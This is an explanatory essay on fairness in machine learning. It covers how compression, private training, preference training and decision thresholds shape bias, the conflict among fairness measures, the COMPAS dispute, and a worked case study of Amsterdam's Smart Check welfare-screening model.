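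Quantising a language model seems to do less damage unless it is extreme. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found slightly more stereotyping and unfairness in quantised models' answers, but also less toxic language. In one test, the models answered questions for which the text gave no basis for choosing between two people. Cutting the weights to three bits raised a Llama model's score for stereotyped answers from 3.8 to 13.0 out of 100 but left a Qwen model's score at 2.2. A buyer would therefore have to test the exact version on offer.

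### Privacy that costs some groups more

Developers who train on medical records or private messages may want to stop outsiders from working out whose records they used. Differentially private training does this by limiting the influence of each record. Every training example has a gradient, the change to the weights that would reduce the model's error on that example. The method shortens any gradient that is longer than a limit S:

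shortened gradient = gradient × min(1, S / length of gradient)

It then adds random noise to the total.

Rare examples tend to have longer gradients because the model has not yet learned to handle them. If the limit on gradient length is 1, a common example with a gradient of length 3 keeps a third of its influence, while a rare one with a gradient of length 12 keeps a twelfth. Each training step also includes few rare examples, so the noise can easily outweigh their effect.

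In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) measured how differentially private training affects accuracy on handwritten digits. They kept only 500 pictures of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s, while private training reached 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s. Shortening the gradients or adding noise alone gave 93% on 8s, so most of the loss came from combining them. They found the same pattern for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African American English. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because limiting the influence of each record also limits the influence of a group with few records.

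A later study, from 2023, suggested that the disparity mostly disappears if developers choose training settings for the private model instead of reusing the ordinary model's settings. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, could not confirm this. In their tests, the disparity varied with the dataset and the measure, and better settings often improved the balance between accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the disparity. Trying out settings on private data also leaks some information about that data.

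### Many models with the same accuracy

Training usually starts from random weights, so developers who run the same program twice get two different models. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained several models to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point. The models did about equally well on the ordinary test, but their accuracy varied much more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

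Equally accurate models can also disagree about particular people, which *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls predictive multiplicity. If two models are each wrong about 100 of the same 1,000 applicants, they may disagree about as many as 200. Suppose each turns away 60 good applicants and invites 40 poor ones. The first turns away 45 good women and 15 good men, and the second turns away 30 of each. The models are equally accurate, so the company can't defend choosing the first by saying that accuracy required it.

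Equally good models can make different decisions about the same person. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas discussed this in 2022 as both an opportunity and a problem. A developer can often choose a fairer model that performs just as well. But when one model rejects a person whom an equally good model would accept, the reason may be no more than a random number used in training, and the developer owes that person a better justification.

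The opportunity has legal consequences in the United States, where lawyers call indirect discrimination "disparate impact". According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), a lender whose credit model has a disparate impact can justify it by showing that it predicts default reasonably well, but the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the lender equally well with less disparate impact. By 2024 several federal and state regulators had told firms to look for such alternatives while developing a model. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, but the order can't repeal the employment statute that contains the test, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it.

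Outsiders seldom have the data to search for an alternative model, but developers do. Developers also normally train many candidates before choosing one, so comparing how the candidates affect different groups adds little work. Black and other colleagues argued in 2024 that companies should therefore have a duty to search for alternatives before using a model for decisions such as hiring or lending. That seems right, at least where the company can lawfully obtain data on group membership.

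How often a less discriminatory model exists depends on the data, the measure of disparity and how much loss of accuracy is treated as negligible. The results so far are encouraging. In 2021 Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani substantially reduced disparities, with negligible loss of accuracy, in problems from education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They set different cut-offs for different groups, which some laws forbid. In 2024 Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun developed a method that either finds a less discriminatory model of a simple type or proves that none exists, and used it to find avoidable disparities in consumer-finance data.

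If developers try enough models on the same 1,000 records, one will show a small gap between groups by chance, so they need to check that model on new records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a formal test for whether a less discriminatory model exists, meaning one that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. The test assumes that no such model exists, and rejects that assumption only if the data make it implausible.

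### What chatbots learn from raters

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on people's preferences. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits those choices:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r for A − r for B)))

If 70% of raters prefer A, the difference in scores will be about 0.85. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case,

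new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(difference in scores / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often. With β set at 0.25, it will now give A about 97% of the time. The 30% of raters who preferred B have almost no effect on what users see, and the developers decided how little when they chose β.

They also decide who does the rating and by what rules. About 40 contractors supplied the ratings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI chose them partly for how well they agreed with its own researchers, but they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Some companies now have a model do much of the rating according to written principles, so more of the values come directly from whoever wrote the principles. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026)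 notes that researchers most often attribute chatbots' political lean to the raters' backgrounds.

Preference training can change what a model says about a group without changing how it treats the group's members. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models, including GPT-4, short texts in African American English and in standard American English, and compared the adjectives the models associated with the writers. The associations for African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of Black people that experiments had recorded among Americans. But the newer models gave mostly positive adjectives when asked about Black people directly. In an imaginary murder trial where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. Preference training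 had improved the direct answers but not the associations with dialect, probably because raters judge answers about race far more often than they compare decisions about speakers of two dialects.

Those models are now several generations old, but in 2025 Minh Duc Bui and colleagues found the same problem in newer ones. They tested the models on seven German dialects, and every model associated dialect speakers with negative traits and made decisions to match. Telling the models explicitly that someone spoke a dialect made the bias worse. This is the reverse of the American result, and it suggests that developers had trained the models to avoid open bias about race but not about German dialect speakers. Neither study covers the models on sale in late 2026, but a buyer can repeat the test on them by sending the same complaint or application in two dialects and comparing the decisions.

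### How much still comes from the data

The best defence of LeCun's broader claim is that design choices mostly enlarge or reduce disparities that the data and the target already created. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) gives unusually direct evidence for this. About 400 AI engineers each built a program to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the training data and whether the engineers got incentives, reminders about bias or technical advice. Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Programs by women, members of minorities and engineers who scored low on a test of implicit prejudice were no less biased than the others.

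Other results support this. Changing only the care-management model's label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it ranked highest. The speech model's error rate was already twice as high for Black speakers as for Asian speakers before anyone removed a layer.

So developers who find a large disparity should look first at the target and the data. But to repair the data, they must know in advance which characteristics matter and have them recorded for everyone. *Bias in the Machine?* credits Hooker with identifying these two conditions, and adds that developers rarely meet them. The effect of biased records can also be hard to predict. Just as the delivery company's files could overrate people with employment gaps, a model trained on prejudiced managers' hires could favour Black applicants, according to *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019). Models can also exaggerate the patterns in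 their data. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found this in both full-sized and compressed models.

Kolluri and colleagues recommend that anyone releasing a compressed model make the error rate of the worst-served group an explicit criterion. The same check makes sense after private training or any other late change to a model. It requires test examples from every group, but far fewer than a balanced training set would.

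## Setting the decision threshold and the fairness measure

The CV tool gave the applicant with a year out of work a score of 0.55, and the company interviewed only people who scored above 0.6. The score came from training, but somebody at the company chose the threshold. A lower threshold would let in more people who turn out to be poor supervisors, and a higher one would turn away more who would have been good, so choosing a threshold means deciding which mistake is worse.

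### Working out a threshold from the costs

Suppose an applicant's score p is the true probability that they would do well. Interviewing them wastes an interview with probability 1 − p, which is a false positive. Rejecting them loses a good supervisor with probability p, a false negative. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

expected cost of interviewing = (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

expected cost of rejecting = p × cost of a false negative

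Interviewing is the cheaper choice when the first figure is smaller than the second, which happens when p is above

threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general theory. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If missing a good supervisor is four times as bad as wasting an interview, it is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If 100 applicants all score 0.3, interviewing them wastes 70 interviews and rejecting them loses 30 good supervisors. The company should reject them if the mistakes are equally bad. At four to one, the 30 lost supervisors count as much as 120 wasted interviews, so it should interview them.

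The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how a threshold weighs the two mistakes. A threshold of 0.6 makes sense only if wasting an interview is one and a half times as bad as losing a good supervisor, which probably nobody at the company believes. Perhaps the managers just didn't have time to interview anyone who scored lower. That is a respectable reason, but the company still decided how much of their time to pay for. Developers who leave the threshold at 0.5, the default in much of the software, are also choosing to treat both mistakes as equally bad.

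The answer depends on whose losses count. If there are plenty of good applicants, wrongly rejecting one does the company little harm, but that person loses a job. The problem is harder for courts. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to flag someone who reoffends is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone who doesn't. A ratio of 2.6 gives a threshold of 28%. A ratio of 15 gives about 6%, so a court would treat people as high-risk even if they had a 93% chance of not reoffending. Better prediction wouldn't help a court choose between those thresholds.

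### Rudner, Jeffrey and the polio vaccine

Philosophers of science debated the same problem in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientific reasoning itself requires value judgments. Many of his contemporaries accepted that values affect which questions scientists study, but thought the reasoning could do without them. Rudner's argument was that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

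Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do with it. Suppose a laboratory has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor inoculating a child will want to be surer that the batch is clean than a vet inoculating a monkey. The laboratory can't serve both well with a single verdict of safe or unsafe, but each can use a probability to decide.

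Rudner had expected this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like science as people normally think of it, since physics textbooks, for example, print Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

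Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, raises the stronger objection to Jeffrey that scientists take such risks long before they report any result. She discusses laboratory studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in animals. The researchers have to choose a level of statistical significance, the standard for counting a difference between dosed and undosed animals as real. A strict level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harm. They also have to decide how to classify unclear data and which background assumptions to use in interpreting it. A regulator who receives only the final figure can't undo those choices and may not know about them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also defends Rudner's conclusion, arguing that scientists who advise policymakers can't avoid value judgements in practice.

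### Models that output only scores

A developer can follow Jeffrey's advice by selling a model that outputs scores and leaving each buyer to set the threshold. This is an improvement on a model that outputs only yes or no, because buyers who weigh false positives and false negatives differently can use the same scores. The scores must be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the people who score 0.2 turn out positive. If 35% of them do, a buyer who uses the formula will set the threshold in the wrong place.

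*Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) argues that errors are weighed against each other earlier, during training. A bank's developers can have the training program count a bad loan as worse than turning away a good customer, or the reverse, and each weighting produces a different model. If they don't specify a weighting, the program counts the two errors equally. The argument is convincing for models that only accept or reject, like the one in Karaca's banking example. It is weaker for models that estimate probabilities, like the CV tool, because developers can train them without deciding how serious each error is.

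That doesn't remove every judgement, because few models are equally reliable at all scores. One may be more accurate around 0.2 and another around 0.5, and a buyer with a threshold of 0.2 would be better off with the first. How the developers measured error in training partly determines which one they end up with. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, stresses that developers often have good scientific reasons for such choices, but adds that convenience matters too and that the evidence alone doesn't settle them. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, point out that training for overall accuracy implicitly treats a correct prediction as worth the same to everyone. A correct diagnosis is worth far more to a patient with a treatable cancer than to one with a cold.

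A developer who sells only scores can truthfully say that the buyer chose the threshold, but the scores themselves still involve value judgements.

### Four ways to compare groups

A single threshold can also affect two groups very differently. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes a hypothetical hiring tool with 100 applicants in blue shoes and 100 in red. In the blue group 50 are qualified, and in the red group 20 are. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

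| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and recommended | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 89% | 67% |

The last four rows correspond to four common measures of fairness, each of which has a technical name as well.

- **Equal selection rates** (demographic parity): the tool recommends the same share of each group.
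- **Equal true positive rates** (equal opportunity): it recommends the same share of the qualified people in each group.
- **Equal false positive rates** (predictive equality): it recommends the same share of the unqualified people in each group.
- **Equal precision** (predictive parity): the same share of the people it recommends are qualified.

This tool passes on the second and third measures and fails on the other two. A qualified applicant has the same chance of being recommended in either colour of shoe. But a manager reviewing the recommendations will find that one in nine of the recommended people in blue shoes is unqualified, compared with one in three of those in red shoes, and may come to distrust the tool's recommendations for the red group. The difference arises because the red group had more unqualified applicants and fewer qualified ones, not because the tool treated its unqualified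 applicants more leniently.

Equal selection rates is the only one of the four measures that a perfect tool would fail, because such a tool would recommend 50 people from one group and 20 from the other. To recommend 30 from each, the employer would have to include at least 10 unqualified people in red shoes. But equal selection rates is also the only measure that doesn't depend on the labels, so someone who suspects that the labels reflect prejudice has good reason to use it instead.

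### Why the measures conflict

The mismatch in precision isn't a peculiarity of this example. Suppose a group has N people and a base rate b, the share who are qualified. Then

true positives = N × b × true positive rate

false positives = N × (1 − b) × false positive rate

Precision is the true positives divided by everyone recommended, so the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − precision) / precision. Setting that equal to the ratio of the two lines above and rearranging gives an identity that Chouldechova published in 2017:

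false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

This is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 10% for the blue group and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10% for the red group, as in the table.

Suppose the employer insists on equal precision and equal true positive rates. The last two terms are then the same for both groups, but b / (1 − b) differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. To reach 89% precision for the red group while recommending 80% of its qualified members, the tool could recommend only 2 of the 80 unqualified people in red shoes. That is a false positive rate of 2.5%, compared with 10% for the blue group.

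When base rates differ, no tool can equalise all three measures unless it makes no false positives or identifies no qualified people. A tool that identifies no qualified people would be useless. A tool with no false positives doesn't have to predict perfectly, though people usually describe this exception as perfect prediction. It could recommend half the qualified people in each group and nobody else, and still equalise all three measures. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a score that is calibrated in both groups can't have both the same average for qualified people in each group and the same average for unqualified people in each group.

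These results rule out only exact equality, so a better tool could still make the gap much smaller. For example, a tool that recommended 90% of the qualified applicants and 2% of the unqualified ones in each group would have a precision of 98% for the blue group and 92% for the red. The gap would shrink from 22 points to 6, and both groups would face fewer mistakes. A developer who cites the impossibility result to excuse a large gap should also have to show that no better model was available.

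### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict became widely known because of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that developed the score, rejected this conclusion.

Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data, which covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants with scores from 1 to 10. ProPublica had counted scores above 4 as high-risk. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a high-risk score. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. Northpointe replied that precision was about equal for both groups. Roughly six in ten people with high-risk scores, Black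 or white, had a new arrest. Other researchers found the scores were also about equally well calibrated for both groups.

Both sides' figures were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. By the identity, equal precision and true positive rates across the two groups would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9, partly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest than of the white defendants who did.

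Northpointe couldn't have closed this gap with a small adjustment. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, with precision also equal, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. She thinks it may be better in some cases to let precision differ, for example by using a different threshold for each group. Allowing even a small difference in precision makes many more combinations of error rates possible.

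A gap can be mathematically unavoidable and still do harm. If a court added a year to the sentence of everyone with a high-risk score, Black defendants who would not have been arrested again would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not have been arrested again. Black defendants' longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

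The base rates are also open to question because they count arrests. Suppose 60% of both groups reoffended, and the police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The records would then show reoffending rates of 51% and 39%, as they do in Broward County. Chouldechova raises this problem, citing figures in which US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Neither ProPublica's measure nor Northpointe's can reveal such a difference in policing.

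### Hedden's coins

Some scholars concluded from the impossibility results that every prediction must be unfair to someone. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson wrote that "race neutrality is not attainable". Brian Hedden thinks this conclusion relies too heavily on the measures. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he looks for a predictor that is obviously fair and checks which measures it fails.

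In his example, people receive coins at random and then go at random into room A or room B. Some coins are weighted, and each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do better. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the rates on their labels, half the people in each room get heads.

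| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

All four measures differ between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal. The coins in room B are closer to 50/50, so their results are harder to predict, but nobody has treated the people there unfairly. Hedden finds that this predictor can fail ten of the eleven measures he examines from the literature at once. The exception is calibration within each group, which he thinks fairness may require, because otherwise the same score would mean different things for different groups. He accepts that failing the other measures can be evidence of unfairness. He also stresses that a fair prediction can feed into an unfair decision, in which case the remedy may be to change the decision or the social conditions behind it.

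One reply, from Eleonora Viganò and colleagues in *People are not coins*, is that different kinds of prediction call for different fairness standards (summarised under the same title in Hertweck, 2023). The label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a risk score describes how other people with similar records behaved. A defendant, unlike a coin's owner, can reasonably object to bearing the errors of a generalisation about other people.

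Loi, Herlitz and Heidari assess the fairness of decisions rather than predictions. They call a decision rule unfair if it gives people different statistical prospects of benefit or harm when they don't differ in any way that justifies different outcomes. If being qualified is what justifies getting a job, this principle seems to require equal true positive rates in hiring. It might require something else for loans or prison sentences, where different things justify the outcome.

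Hedden's example shows that a gap in error rates doesn't prove unfairness. But nobody could know more about the coins in room B, while a developer can usually find out more about an applicant. Suppose the employer has detailed files on people in blue shoes and none on people in red shoes, so the tool gives everyone in red a score of 0.2, their group's base rate. Those scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.5 the employer rejects all 20 qualified people in red shoes. The problem shows up in the red group's true positive rate, which is zero, but not in a check of calibration.

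In a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the statistician Sharad Goel agreed that calibration does little to guarantee equitable decisions, but warned that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. The employer could equalise the true positive rates by rejecting every qualified person in blue shoes as well, which wouldn't help anyone in red. It is therefore better to investigate a gap in error rates than to force it to zero.

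### Choosing a measure

Developers still have to decide which gaps between groups to measure. Amsterdam had to choose one measure for its welfare screening model, and a draft EU standard on bias metrics would make providers justify their choice. A useful starting point is what happens to the people the system flags. If they are investigated for fraud, the false positive rate shows how often innocent people in each group face an investigation. If they get extra medical care, the true positive rate matters more, because the people the system misses go without. Precision matters most when staff act on flags without checking them, because if it is lower for one group, staff will be wrong more often about the people flagged in that group.

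Equalising any of these rates may require a separate threshold for each group. By the cost formula, an employer who uses a threshold of 0.5 for applicants in blue shoes and 0.2 for those in red is treating the loss of a qualified applicant as four times as bad as a wasted interview if the applicant wears red, but only equally bad if they wear blue. There may be a good reason for this, such as making up for years in which the employer turned away people in red shoes.

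## A worked case: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The developers chose a type of model that staff could inspect, measured its mistakes for different groups, corrected the bias they found, and compared the model with the caseworkers it was meant to replace. Despite these precautions, the model was biased in the opposite direction when they tried it on live applications, and the city ended the project.

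### What the city built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases by having a model take over the caseworker's first screening. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city wanted to keep people from running up debts, since anyone who is overpaid has to pay the money back.

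The developers used an "explainable boosting machine". In its basic form, this kind of model works out a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up:

z = starting value + contribution of assets + contribution of number of addresses + …

It then converts z to a score between 0 and 1, as the CV tool does. Each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line, and staff can look up how much any feature raised a particular score. Smart Check had 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

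The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary screening. Investigators mostly see cases that somebody already found suspicious, so the difference is no surprise, but it changes what a score means. Suppose exactly half the training cases were investigation-worthy, 7% of live applications are, and each kind of application otherwise looks the same in both sets. Then

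real odds = odds from the score × (0.07 / 0.93)

A score of 0.56 gives odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27. The real odds are therefore about 0.096, a probability of roughly 9%. If the score were the real probability, a threshold of 0.56 would imply that a needless investigation is about a quarter worse than a missed one. On live applications, the cost formula implies instead that a missed investigation is about ten times as bad as a needless one. The city wanted fewer investigations, so it is very unlikely to have intended this. To investigate only when the real probability was above 56%, it would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

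The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member group that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Their comments led the developers to use fewer features and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to stop, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, says that the council "provided valuable input" but doesn't mention this objection.

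### Four measures of the first model

The most detailed figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by a group of investigative journalists. For the first version of the model, it gives these results:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
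| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants less favourably by every measure except the second, 1 minus precision, by which it did worse for Dutch applicants. A phrase such as "more likely to be wrongly flagged" could refer to any of the last three rows. Lighthouse Reports writes that non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected, which fits the last row, where the ratio is 1.29. The ratio of the false positive rates is 1.70.

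The table also contains the base rates. The share of a whole group that the model wrongly flags equals the share not worth investigating times the false positive rate, so

non-Dutch: 17.68 / 43.88 = 40% not worth investigating, a base rate of about 60%

Dutch: 13.70 / 25.86 = 53% not worth investigating, a base rate of about 47%

Subtracting the wrongly flagged from everyone flagged leaves 35.36% of the non-Dutch group and 20.88% of the Dutch group correctly flagged. Dividing by the base rates gives true positive rates of 59% and 44%. The identity from the previous section then gives

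non-Dutch: (0.597 / 0.403) × (0.333 / 0.667) × 0.592 = about 44%

Dutch: (0.470 / 0.530) × (0.396 / 0.604) × 0.444 = about 26%

These match the false positive rates in the table, so the published figures are consistent with one another, though the labels behind them could still be wrong.

The base rates are so high that the figures probably describe past investigations rather than ordinary applicants. If precision and true positive rates had been the same for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch people, close to the actual ratio. It therefore matters whether the base rates reflect how applicants behaved or how staff chose whom to investigate.

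The city's figures give some reason to suspect the second, because caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Perhaps they referred Dutch applicants for investigation on slight suspicion and non-Dutch applicants only on strong evidence. A smaller share of the investigations of Dutch people would then have found mistakes, and the files would show a lower rate of mistakes for them even if both groups made mistakes equally often. A model trained on those files would learn to flag non-Dutch people more often. This would explain why the caseworkers and the first model had opposite biases, but nobody has shown that it happened.

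### The measure the city chose

The city decided to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, shown in the last row of the table. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden and that the groups should bear it equally. It rejected the second row because it thought that row measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable people.

Wrongly flagging the same share of each group can still leave innocent people in one group at greater risk of investigation. With base rates of 60% for non-Dutch people and 47% for Dutch people, wrongly flagging 14% of each group would mean flagging about 35% of the non-Dutch people who had made no mistake and 26% of the Dutch people who had made none. The gap between these false positive rates nearly disappears when base rates are low. If 7% of one group and 5% of the other were worth investigating, both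 rates would be about 15%. So the choice between equalizing the share wrongly flagged and equalizing the false positive rate matters a great deal on the training data and probably very little in live use.

The city's measure is also easier to calculate. Developers only need to check the applications the model flagged and count the rest. To calculate a false positive rate, they also need to know which unflagged applications were sound, and investigators have the least reason to open those.

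### Reweighting the training data

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), published the same spring, warned that models often become biased by using sensitive information such as age or gender, but Smart Check used neither age nor gender.

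The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some files count for more than others. A common version of the method uses

weight = number of files expected if nationality and label were unrelated / actual number

Suppose there are 1,000 files, half of them investigation-worthy.

| | Files | Investigation-worthy | Weight if worthy | Weight if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
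| Western nationality | 500 | 200 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western nationality | 500 | 300 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

If nationality and label were unrelated, each group would have 250 investigation-worthy files, so each of the 200 in the Western group gets a weight of 250 / 200 = 1.25. After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 50%. Treating a feature that correlates with nationality as a sign of error then improves the model's fit to the training data less. The developers need people's nationality for the training files, but the finished model doesn't use it.

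The method aims to remove the whole difference between the groups' labels. That would be reasonable if non-Western applicants had been investigated on stronger evidence. But if some of the difference was real, removing it would make the model too lenient towards one group and too strict towards the other.

Reweighting worked on the test applications, where the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. The city's tests also suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, accordingly stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still included that statement in September 2025, two years after the city had stopped using the model.

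The correction widened disparities that the city's chosen measure didn't capture. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap grew too. Lighthouse Reports found the disparity for parents, which the city hadn't examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing the results by migration background could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

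### What happened in the pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, though the register gives April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

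The published accounts disagree about how the city made that last comparison. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city compared the model with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, which is weaker evidence.

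The project team wanted about another year to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

### Why the bias may have changed direction

The threshold probably explains the extra investigations. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that it was too low for live applications and that the city could easily have raised it. But a low threshold doesn't obviously explain why the model went from wrongly flagging too many non-Dutch people to wrongly flagging too many Dutch people.

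Overcorrection might explain the change, since the reweighting pushed in the same direction. The developers judged its success on one batch of applications. If they adjusted the model until that batch showed equal shares, some of the equality may have been specific to that batch. Overcorrection can't easily explain the change between men and women, however, because the city didn't try to correct for sex.

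The applicants may also have changed. The test applications were more than a year older than those in the pilot, and a model's error rates for a group can change when the group's members apply for different reasons or have different finances. To check this, the city could compare the 15 features for each group in the two periods.

Chance could also explain the difference, at least between women and men. If the pilot had 800 of each and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be about 17%, or about 25 more people. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in eleven. The real numbers may make chance a more or less likely explanation, but anyone who compares several groups in 1,600 applications should expect some sizeable gaps to arise by chance.

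The staff who checked the flags may also have changed more than the model did. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. A flag counts as wrong when an investigator decides that the application didn't deserve one. If investigators in the pilot cleared women or Dutch people more readily than investigators in the earlier test did, the model would appear more biased against those groups.

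None of these explanations has been proved, and several could be true at once. A better pilot could have distinguished between some of them. The city could have run the original and reweighted models on the same new applications, and had two investigators judge each case without knowing which model had flagged it. Investigating a small random sample of unflagged applications would have given a real base rate, but it would also have troubled some people for no reason.

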